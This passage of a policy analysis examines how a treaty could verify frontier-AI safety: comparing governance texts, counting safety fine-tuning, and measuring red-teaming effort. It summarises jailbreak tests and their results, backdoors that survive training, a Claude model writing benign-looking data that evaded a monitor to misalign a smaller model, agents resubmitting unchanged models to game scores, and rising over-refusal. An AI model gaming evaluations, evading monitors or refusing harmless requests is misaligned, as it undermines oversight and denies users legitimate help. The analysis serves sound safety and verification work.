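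In December the companies agreed on dates. By the end of 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are also to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audit itself has no deadline. An inspector could therefore confirm on 1 January that a company had signed a contract with an auditor, but the auditor might not have done any work yet.

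The January standards could matter more than the rest of the accord. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they published common minimums, the United States would have something comparable to the Chinese appendix. But the word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own standards, so they could all comply with different standards that no outsider has read.

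Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit if the government required auditors to be accredited. The question is still fair, because the accord requires the auditor to be independent but sets no qualifications, and a foreign government would be unlikely to trust an auditor whom the developer had chosen and paid.

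California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

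The larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played. The act does not prescribe particular tests or an amount of testing, but unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, it obliges companies to carry out their plans. If a Californian developer publishes a framework promising 500 hours of red-teaming and carries out 300, it has broken the law. Developers have more discretion over the amount of testing if their frameworks do not specify a number.

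The act's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which may be less than a company saves by skipping the work, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Developers' safety frameworks are public, so embarrassment may be a stronger incentive to comply. This publicity is also the act's main lesson for a treaty, because a Chinese official can read the safety framework of every large Californian developer today, compare it with what Chinese companies do, and ask about the gaps.

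### Whether a secret specification could serve a treaty

The federal government has written a more specific text but will not publish it. An executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026), called for collaboration with companies on securing advanced AI and ordered officials to produce, within 60 days, a framework for testing frontier models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that companies may submit models "up to 30 days" before release. Taken literally, this sets a maximum, so a company could also submit its model the evening before release.

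The White House announced that it had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Some details came out when a non-profit group, Protect Democracy Project, sued for the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's answer of 30 October. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and the government is withholding all of it, partly on national security grounds. It also withheld 28 records of messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government refused despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

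According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the threshold that decides which models the framework covers is classified. This is a personal blog post and therefore a weak source, but the claim fits the government's reasons for withholding the document.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Forlini reports that in June the US government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned. Companies have a clear reason to cooperate with a government that can do this, but that power gives China no way of knowing what a company did to satisfy the government.

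If the two governments agreed to each test their own companies' models under their own secret rules, Washington could tell Beijing that a model had passed, but Beijing would not know what the tests were, how hard the testers had tried, or what score would have counted as a failure. Beijing could only decide whether to trust Washington, which is the problem verification is supposed to solve.

A specification can work between states even if it is kept secret from the public. The detailed inspection arrangements that the IAEA agrees with each state are usually confidential, and one of the three annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention is about protecting confidential information. Both systems depend on the inspectors and the inspected state having the same text. The American framework could meet that condition if the US government shared its seven pages with the other parties to a treaty.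 That would be politically awkward, because the government would have to tell China things it has refused to tell American voters.

The test questions have to stay secret. If an agreement published them, developers could train their models to answer those questions well without making the models any safer. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks might also teach readers something dangerous. These reasons apply much less to the rest of the specification, so an agreement could publish the number and subjects of the questions, the testing conditions and the pass mark. Each government could deposit a digital fingerprint of its question file before testing began, so that it could not swap the questions afterwards without being detected.

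If test questions are sealed, an American agency could write ones that Chinese models would be likely to fail for reasons unrelated to danger. To guard against this, each side could open a random tenth of the other's questions, check that they are fair, and retire them. The two sides could then run the remaining questions under confidential computing.

A classified threshold is harder to accommodate, because an inspector who does not know it cannot tell whether a company had to test its model. Governments may want to keep the threshold secret because it could reveal which capabilities worry their intelligence agencies. Europe and California avoid this problem by basing their thresholds on the number of training operations, which they can publish without revealing those concerns. That number is a crude guide to danger, since a small model can be good at biology and a huge one useless at it.

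Secrecy also shuts out developers who were not invited to the briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the American left and right has asked for the framework's publication. A treaty meant to bind every developer of a powerful model would have to cover companies that do not exist yet, which could hardly prepare the required evidence without knowing what it was.

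### The texts compared by element

A negotiator could combine the Chinese format with the European list of risks and a trigger based on training operations, and require developers to publish their plans as California does. The draft would still lack two of its most important numbers, a minimum amount of safety fine-tuning and a minimum number of red-teaming hours, because none of the four published texts sets either.

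| Element | GB/T 45654-2025 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord | US testing framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service for the public; new assessment after important updates | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; full assessment before market release | "Frontier models", with no threshold | Reportedly classified | Above 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue |
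| Action | Test answers, refusals and training data; take some measure to train for safety | Assess risks, evaluate the model, reduce unacceptable risks | Set up controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | Voluntary submission for testing before release | Write, publish and follow a framework; report on each new model |
| Quantity | Exact sizes for question banks and samples; none for safety training | 20 business days, as an example | None | Secret, apart from "up to 30 days" | None, unless the developer's framework sets one |
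| Conditions | Unfiltered model output; separate people label and review safety data | State-of-the-art elicitation; qualified staff; usually outside evaluators | Auditor must be independent | Secret, apart from the existence of "trusted partners" | Chosen by the developer |
| Evidence | Training records, review logs, test results | Framework and reports sent to the AI Office | Reports to the board committee | Secret | Published framework and model reports |
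| Method of checking | Assessor samples items and reads records | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model | Auditor checks that controls work "as intended" | Secret | No routine inspection; attorney general can sue |
| Decision rule | Compliant only if the assessor obtains every required result | AI Office's judgment, with review by the EU court | None | Secret | A court's judgment on whether the developer kept to the act and its own framework |

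## Setting a minimum amount of safety fine-tuning

Existing texts set no minimum amount of safety fine-tuning. A treaty could set one in a single sentence, such as "at least 10,000 examples of safety fine-tuning before release". The value of negotiating such a requirement depends on what the examples are, how an inspector would count them, and whether 10,000 make a model noticeably safer than 1,000.

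### Four ways of training a model for safety

The simplest method uses demonstrations, such as a request for help culturing anthrax paired with a refusal and an offer to explain how the vaccine works. Training makes the model more likely to produce each token (word fragment) of that answer in turn. The procedure is the same as in pre-training, but uses far less text, chosen more carefully.

A preference comparison consists of one request, two answers and a label showing which answer is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the model to increase the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The model therefore also learns from answers it should avoid.

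In reinforcement learning against written rules, the model being trained writes several answers to each request, and a second model grades them against a rule, such as a ban on giving quantities or temperatures for making a nerve agent. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore writes most of the training text during the run, and the developer may never save it.

Developers can also train a model to reason about the rules, for instance by having it explain why one action is better than another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes on its Alignment Science blog that demonstrations alone are often insufficient, that teaching the underlying principles can work better, and that combining the two appeared to work best. Its material includes documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, and stories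 about AIs behaving admirably.

The word "example" needs a definition for each fine-tuning method. If a model makes 64 graded attempts at each of 157 requests, the developer could report either 157 examples or just over 10,000.

### What an inspector could count

Negotiators could measure the dose, meaning the amount of safety fine-tuning, in at least six units.

| Unit | What it counts | Where an inspector would find it | How a developer could inflate it |
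|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Separate training items | Data files, after removing duplicates | Rephrase one request a hundred times |
| Tokens | Text the model processes | Training log and data files | Write long-winded answers or repeat the data |
| Training steps | Adjustments to the weights | Training log | Use fewer examples in each step |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations | Chip logs, or an estimate from model size and tokens | Repeat the data or run wasteful software |
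| Share of post-training computation | Safety training as a fraction of all training after pre-training | Logs of every later training run | Relabel ordinary training as safety training |
| Coverage | Listed risks that have enough examples | Labels in the data files, plus a sample to read | File irrelevant examples under a neglected risk |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights on 12,000 safety demonstrations averaging 250 tokens each. The training goes through the full set twice, using 64 demonstrations in each step. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so this run takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. All of the developer's post-training takes 10²⁴ operations in total. The minimums below are illustrative.

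| Unit | Minimum | This run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 12,000 | Pass |
| Tokens | 5 million | 6 million, or 3 million without repeats | Depends on the definition |
| Training steps | 500 | 375 | Fail |
| Computation | 10¹⁹ operations | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Pass |
| Share of post-training computation | 1% | About 0.002% | Fail |
| Coverage | 300 examples on each of 20 risks | Only 40 on biological weapons | Fail |

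The developer would pass with the same data if it used 32 demonstrations in each step instead of 64, because it would then get 750 steps. The same data would fail the computation test on a model a tenth of the size. To reach 1% of post-training computation, the developer would need more than 500 times as much safety text, so it would be tempted to relabel some of its other training as safety training.

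Computation works fairly well as a trigger for an agreement, but it is a poor unit for setting a minimum amount of safety fine-tuning. The whole run uses less than a five-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that might bring a model under the agreement, far too little for chip monitoring to detect. The most useful unit is the number of examples for each risk, because an inspector can check it by opening the files, removing near-duplicates and reading a sample. The inspector would also see that only 40 of the 12,000 examples cover biological weapons, which the total alone would not show.

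### How much safety more data buys

In 2024 Bianchi and colleagues found that a small amount of safety data made models much safer, but more than about 2,000 examples increased over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for building a small data set. Later experiments also found that small sets can work well, but their results differ on the number of examples.

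Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested the widest range of training amounts. They used DPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on between 100 and 63,094 preference comparisons, then attacked it with prompts designed to suppress refusals. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited behaviour, was 34.9% without the training, 34.6% after 100 comparisons, 31.4% after 1,000, 19.8% after 10,000 and 9.9% after all 63,094. Each doubling between 10,000 and 40,000 lowered the rate by about four percentage points, so each additional comparison reduced it by less.

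A repeat of the experiment used only comparisons between one safe and one unsafe answer. With this cleaner data, 2,000 comparisons brought the rate down to 12.8%, and 5,406 brought it down to 0.3%. Under a treaty requiring at least 10,000 examples, the model with a 0.3% rate would fail and the one with a 9.9% rate would pass. Each setting above 200 comparisons was run only once, and larger sets also meant more training steps, so the results do not isolate the effect of data quantity.

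Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with demonstrations. Half of their 2,400 examples are dangerous requests and half are harmless requests that look dangerous. They trained a Llama 3.1 model separately on this set and on several larger ones, then averaged its results over tests of safety and of over-refusal. The model trained on their set gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time and refused harmless requests 27.7% of the time. With WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples, those rates were 10.8% and 28.5%, even though training took 289 chip-hours instead of one.

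Fine-tuning on another set, TRIDENT-Edge, which had 19,000 examples, produced 2.0% unsafe answers but 49.2% over-refusal. A random 2,400 of those examples produced 2.3% unsafe answers and slightly more over-refusal, so the other 16,600 or so made very little difference to safety. Li and colleagues designed the small set that performed best overall, but this comparison doesn't depend on that set's design.

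Evidence from a frontier developer also favours small training sets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They could recover the training set size for 1,449 methods. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and for seven of the ten problems, size had almost no correlation with the method's score. This evidence is observational, since the methods also differed in other ways.

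In another test, an agent had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65% in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model after the company's full alignment training. Tülu 3, a published training recipe, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Reputable developers may therefore use numbers of examples that differ by a factor of more than 100, although these two projects had different aims and started from different models.

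The order of training also matters. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which used preference comparisons throughout, an 8-billion-weight model gave harmful answers 24.4% of the time after training in planned stages on half of a data set, against 58.5% after ordinary training on all of it. Using more safety data can also make a model less safe. In *DataRx* (2026), a few examples from one safety set greatly reduced attack success, but increasing their share sometimes raised it again, possibly because the model had learned too narrow a range of risks.

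A minimum may also need to vary with the size of the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to hold a safety target as B = aN^α, where N is the model's size and a and α depend on the risk. In data on small text classifiers, the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger would need about four times the computation. But each example would take about ten times the computation, so the larger model would need only about 40% as many examples. A minimum set in operations should therefore rise with model size, while one set in examples should fall. That exponent should not be applied directly to a frontier model, and Canale's other measurements give different exponents for different behaviours.

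None of this evidence supports a precise minimum such as 10,000 examples, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can have a larger effect than hundreds of thousands of worse ones.

### Over-refusal and later training

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model's attack success rate on one test fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3% after safety training on dangerous requests alone. But refusals of harmless requests phrased like attacks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32–36%.

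A treaty that counted only refusals would reward training that makes models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Customers dislike such models, so developers would have a commercial reason to weaken the refusals after the inspector had counted the examples. A minimum should therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as the set built by Li and colleagues does. The effect of safety training on over-refusal also varies between models. After the DPO training in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, over-refusal rose from 48% to 69% in the model with 1.5 billion weights but fell slightly in one with 8 billion.

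Developers can also undo safety training without meaning to. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained models on 20,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, and the average success rate of a role-play attack rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a broader test in which training on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven chat models. The median increase in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks mostly had little effect, though training on school mathematics weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points.

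Training the same model on the same data can still give different results. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the order of the data, altered harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. An inspector who knows exactly what later training a developer did therefore still cannot predict how safe the model remains.

The damage is greater when some of the later data is harmful. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, the harmfulness score of an ordinarily fine-tuned model rose from 16 to 63 as the amount of mixed user data grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. A developer could therefore meet any minimum for safety fine-tuning, train the model further, and release an unsafe model with its safety fine-tuning records intact.

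The clause has to apply to the weights that the developer releases. Developers often alternate between kinds of training, so they would have to reorganise their work if the clause required safety fine-tuning to be the last stage. A better rule would let them keep alternating, provided that they repeat a specified part of the safety training and measure its effect again before release.

### Which safety work counts

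Safety fine-tuning is only part of what makes a model safe. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pre-training data or add material about good behaviour. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* lists several research papers on adding such material. Developers may also mix safety training into ordinary training, or filter the finished model's inputs and outputs. An agreement needs to specify which of these measures count towards the minimum.

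An Anthropic experiment shows how earlier training can change the effect of a given amount of fine-tuning. One model was first trained on documents that attributed its cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, and each generalised towards the value in its own documents. An inspector counting fine-tuning examples would have recorded the same number for both.

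The count of 2,400 examples in the Claude Opus 4.8 experiment has the same problem. Chen and colleagues explain that the early version had already received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, so starting the count earlier would have given a larger number for the same final model.

Data that teaches ability and safety together is harder to classify. China's standard, in CSET's translation, separates "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to complete tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. An example that teaches a medical model to calculate a safe dose of morphine, and to question a lethal one, serves both purposes. The standard also recommends storing safety data separately, but its assessment treats this as optional. A treaty should make it compulsory so that inspectors know which files to count.

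Filters can be very effective without changing the weights. After ordinary fine-tuning had weakened a 14-billion-weight model, Guan and colleagues used a probe of its internal activity to block suspicious answers, which cut average attack success from 50.0% to 4.2%. A developer could reasonably want credit for such a filter, but there is no sensible way to convert it into a number of training examples. The filter's protection would also be lost if someone downloaded the weights and ran them without it.

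The easiest rule to verify would count only examples that the developer designates as safety data before training and uses after pre-training. Developers would report their filters and pre-training work separately, and neither would reduce the minimum. This rule is unfair to a company that does little fine-tuning, which would need another way to comply. Letting every developer choose what counts would be worse, because a large company could find 10,000 arguably relevant examples in almost any training set.

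Even a clear boundary does not guarantee that the examples make the model safer. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write training data that looked harmless but would misalign a small research model. Claude could practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, where monitors are one of several defences. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic also uses fiction to improve alignment, so inspectors could not solve the problem by excluding stories. By reading a sample, they could catch empty or repetitive examples but could not establish what a model would learn from the whole set.

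### A fixed amount or a measured effect

An agreement could instead require each developer to keep training until its model achieved a measured result, such as an attack success rate below 5% on an agreed test. This rule would correctly pass the model that Guan and colleagues trained on 5,406 clean comparisons and fail the one trained on 63,094. It would also matter less where the developer had done its safety work, because the test would measure the combined result.

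A minimum effect is harder to check than a minimum number of examples. An inspector can count stored examples years later without running the model, but measuring an effect requires access to the weights, suitable test questions and a reliable way of grading the answers. Guan and colleagues compared three sets of grading instructions with a person's verdicts on 624 answers. The oldest set wrongly marked 11.2% of the safe answers as harmful, and the newest 2.3%. With the oldest instructions, a model that never gave a harmful answer could appear to have an attack success rate of about 11% and fail a 5% limit.

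The choice of measure can also reverse the finding. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares harmful answers with answers that comply with a request, some of which are safe. As training continued on a model with 1 billion weights, harmful answers decreased while compliance increased. Unless the agreement specifies which measure to use, one inspector could conclude that the model had become safer and another that it had become less safe.

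A developer could also pass by repeating the test until it got lucky. Suppose the true attack success rate is 6%, the limit is 5%, and each test uses 300 randomly chosen questions. The model has about a 28% chance of passing any one test, but about an 80% chance of passing at least one of five. This concern is realistic because Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score. Inspectors would need a record of every test, including the failures, and a rule for combining the results.

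The easiest way to reach a safety target is often to refuse more requests. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to improve ten behaviours at once in a 32-billion-weight model, the highest-scoring version scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. A rule based on effect therefore needs a limit on over-refusal, like the 5% limit in China's appendix, and inspectors must measure over-refusal too.

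A test can also miss the danger. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, in models of five sizes. Training removed the backdoor quickly when the trigger was known, but failed to remove it at four of the five sizes when the trigger was unknown. If the agreed test did not include the trigger, a developer could train a model until it reached the target and still leave the backdoor in place.

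The best clause would set a low minimum number of examples and also require the training to have a measured effect on a test. Fifty examples for each of 20 listed risks, plus an equal number of harmless look-alikes, would total 2,000. That is fewer than the 2,400 used successfully by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, so it should not burden a serious developer. If a developer had only 300 examples, an inspector could establish a breach from its files alone, even if the two governments still disagreed about how to grade the test.

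## Measuring and requiring red-teaming effort

An attack success rate depends on who is attacking. A model is fairly well defended if specialists who attack it for a month succeed in 5% of their attempts, but not if a script of old, publicly known prompts succeeds as often. A clause that limits the attack success rate must therefore also state how much effort the testers have to make. The rewritten clause discussed earlier required 500 hours of work by people, but hours are only one measure of effort, and a developer can inflate any such measure.

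### Eight measures of effort

Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous requests in a field, such as chemical weapons, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

| Measure | What a verifier could confirm | How a developer could pad it |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Whether time sheets, login records and transcripts agree | Use slow testers, or have one person watch software run |
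| Number of testers | Contracts and user accounts | Add junior staff who repeat each other's ideas |
| Skill of testers | Qualifications, past findings, performance on a practice model | Hire famous names for an hour each |
| Attempts | Number of logged conversations | Run near-copies of one attack |
| Money | Invoices and computing bills | Pay a friendly contractor too much |
| Calendar time | Start and end dates | Leave the test open while nobody works on it |
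| Level of access | Account settings and a fingerprint of the tested weights | Cap the testers' messages, or give them stricter filters than customers get |
| Time or cost to first success | Dated transcripts | Choose weak testers, or define success narrowly |

Calendar time is the easiest of these to confirm and probably the least informative, since a test could run for 20 business days, the European Code's example, with almost no one working on it. Skill matters much more but is hard to confirm. A degree in microbiology shows that a tester can recognise a dangerous answer, but not that they can get a model to produce one. The right skills also depend on the model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI prioritised natural science and cybersecurity when testing GPT-4, but misinformation and bias when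 testing the image generator DALL-E 3.

They also compare four levels of access. Testers who attack an early version without safeguards learn something about what the model can do, but little about the product that customers will use. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but the public already has access by then. For a rule about safeguards, the best choice is the version the developer is about to release, with all its safeguards running. If the developer plans to publish the weights, an agreement could require a second test without the filters.

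### What a run of failed attempts proves

Suppose a weakness shows in a share p of attempts. If testers make n independent attempts, the chance that every one fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding the weakness at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 1,000 attempts, testers are almost certain to find a weakness that appears in 1% of attempts. They have a 63% chance of finding one that appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, and a less than 10% chance of finding one that appears once in 10,000.

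An inspector usually has the reverse problem. The records show 1,000 failed attempts, and the inspector wants to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, the value of p at which 1,000 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%.

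A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 successes if users of the released model made 10 million attempts of the same kind. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need to make about 3 million attempts with no successes, which is feasible only with automated testing.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but skilled testers learn from partial answers and change their next attempt, so their chance of success rises as they work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, with a panel of three other models checking each apparent success. The remaining successes came mainly from attacks that adapted over repeated tries, while the safeguards stopped nearly all attacks that disguised the request in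 a fixed way. A log of 1,000 fixed attacks is therefore very different evidence from a log of 1,000 adaptive ones.

Repetition has the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 attempts consist of 20 ideas, each tried in 50 different wordings, and that all 50 versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have made only 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. If 1,000 attempts by beginners all fail, p is probably below 0.3% for beginners, but it could be 20% for a specialist. An agreement could reasonably use the 3/n bound for automated tests that draw attacks at random from a fixed collection, because the assumptions roughly hold there. It should not use the bound to infer a model's safety from a human red team's log.

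### The FAR.AI Minimal Standard

The parties have to agree on what a success is before anyone can count successes. SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model. Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more new capability, works on more tasks, takes less effort to use, or is easier to discover. The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but two inspectors could easily score the same jailbreak differently.

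FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in Berkeley, California, published a more mechanical definition in July 2026 as part of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard and the first tests against it. The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tried these 1,500 combinations on up to 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

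Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the test has three stages. A combination must first succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new requests. Finally, the team runs the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that succeeds on at least 54 of them (75%) counts as a universal jailbreak, even if it does so in only one domain.

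The results for the four companies' flagship models of July 2026 were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided trials | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These counts are probably too low. Software graded the answers, and people checked 600 of them. The software had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold.

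The $58 and $278 are simply what FAR.AI spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also give a more elaborate estimate of what one attacker would have to spend to find a single universal jailbreak:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one works × a correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that pass are tested on 103 requests, the smallest number needed to reliably distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The last factor addresses the repetition problem. Ten working versions of one idea are a single discovery, so they should not make a model look ten times easier to break. Where FAR.AI found nothing, it calculated a minimum cost of about $14,200 in each domain, using the same reasoning as the 3/n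 bound.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and counts only the charges for using the model, not wages. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies because these are expensive to run on this scale, but they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. A score of zero therefore shows only that a model resisted fixed attacks.

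The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. For Grok 4.5, the simple average is $58. The longer formula gives between $102 and $206 in the four domains where FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, or between $719 and $954 if the attacker skips the first screening. The ranking of the models hardly changes, so the method is good for comparisons. But a treaty that set a minimum of $500 would have to specify every step of the calculation, including the price per query. Otherwise a developer could double the apparent strength of its safeguards by doubling its prices. The treaty could avoid this pricing problem by counting queries instead of dollars.

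The test is precise, but the requirement attached to it is less so. Developers must have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that leave no readily discoverable jailbreak of these kinds, so the verdict on a model with one or two universal jailbreaks could depend on interpretation. Negotiators could replace that wording with a numerical limit, such as no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and it also says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure.

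### Counting attempts does not measure skill

The random and expert-guided trials used the same building blocks, requests and graders, but differed in who chose the combinations. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random trials produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. For Gemini, ten trials drawn from the random set would have about a 17% chance of including a universal jailbreak, compared with more than 99% for ten from the expert's set.

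If a clause measured effort by the number of attempts, the random search's 1,000 trials would count as twice the effort of the expert's 500. The expert-guided search would count as one person's effort if the clause measured the number of testers instead.

Random testing still has some value. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert testing agreed closely on which domains were weakest in the two vulnerable models, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Low-effort random trials may therefore be enough to show that a model is poorly defended, though they are much less informative about a well-defended one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 by either method, but experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found one that worked on every malicious cyber query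 OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. FAR.AI tested the model later, so OpenAI may have fixed that weakness by then.

An agreement could measure testers' skill directly by giving them a practice model with known weaknesses. If random search takes about 56 trials on average to find a universal jailbreak in the practice model, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a team that takes 50 has shown no particular skill, but a team that takes two or three, and can do it again on a second model, is probably skilled. The parties would have to replace the practice models regularly, because testers would soon learn the models' weaknesses.

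### Effort reported by Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives unusually detailed figures for attacks on the model's cyber safeguards.

| Testers | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, with rewards for successful attacks | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
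| 10a Labs, a security firm | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, another testing firm | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, then about five on a different method | One difficult task and several simpler ones completed; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |

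The 3/n rule would put the rate of universal jailbreaks in the public bounty below 0.003% of attempts. But 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many were probably short or repetitive. The participants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model, and they attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges these limits. An inspector who saw only "1,000 hours" in a declaration would not know how many attempts were made, which model was attacked, or that participants could not automate their attacks in this way.

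AISI achieved its first result much faster, but its target was easier because its early jailbreak obtained answers to single questions, whereas the bounty required whole tasks. AISI warned that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were, partly because it was still adapting its methods. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but whether they did depends on which of AISI's results counts as breaking them.

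The US government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models, mentioned earlier, are another reason for caution. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. More than 1,000 hours of testing had not prevented this.

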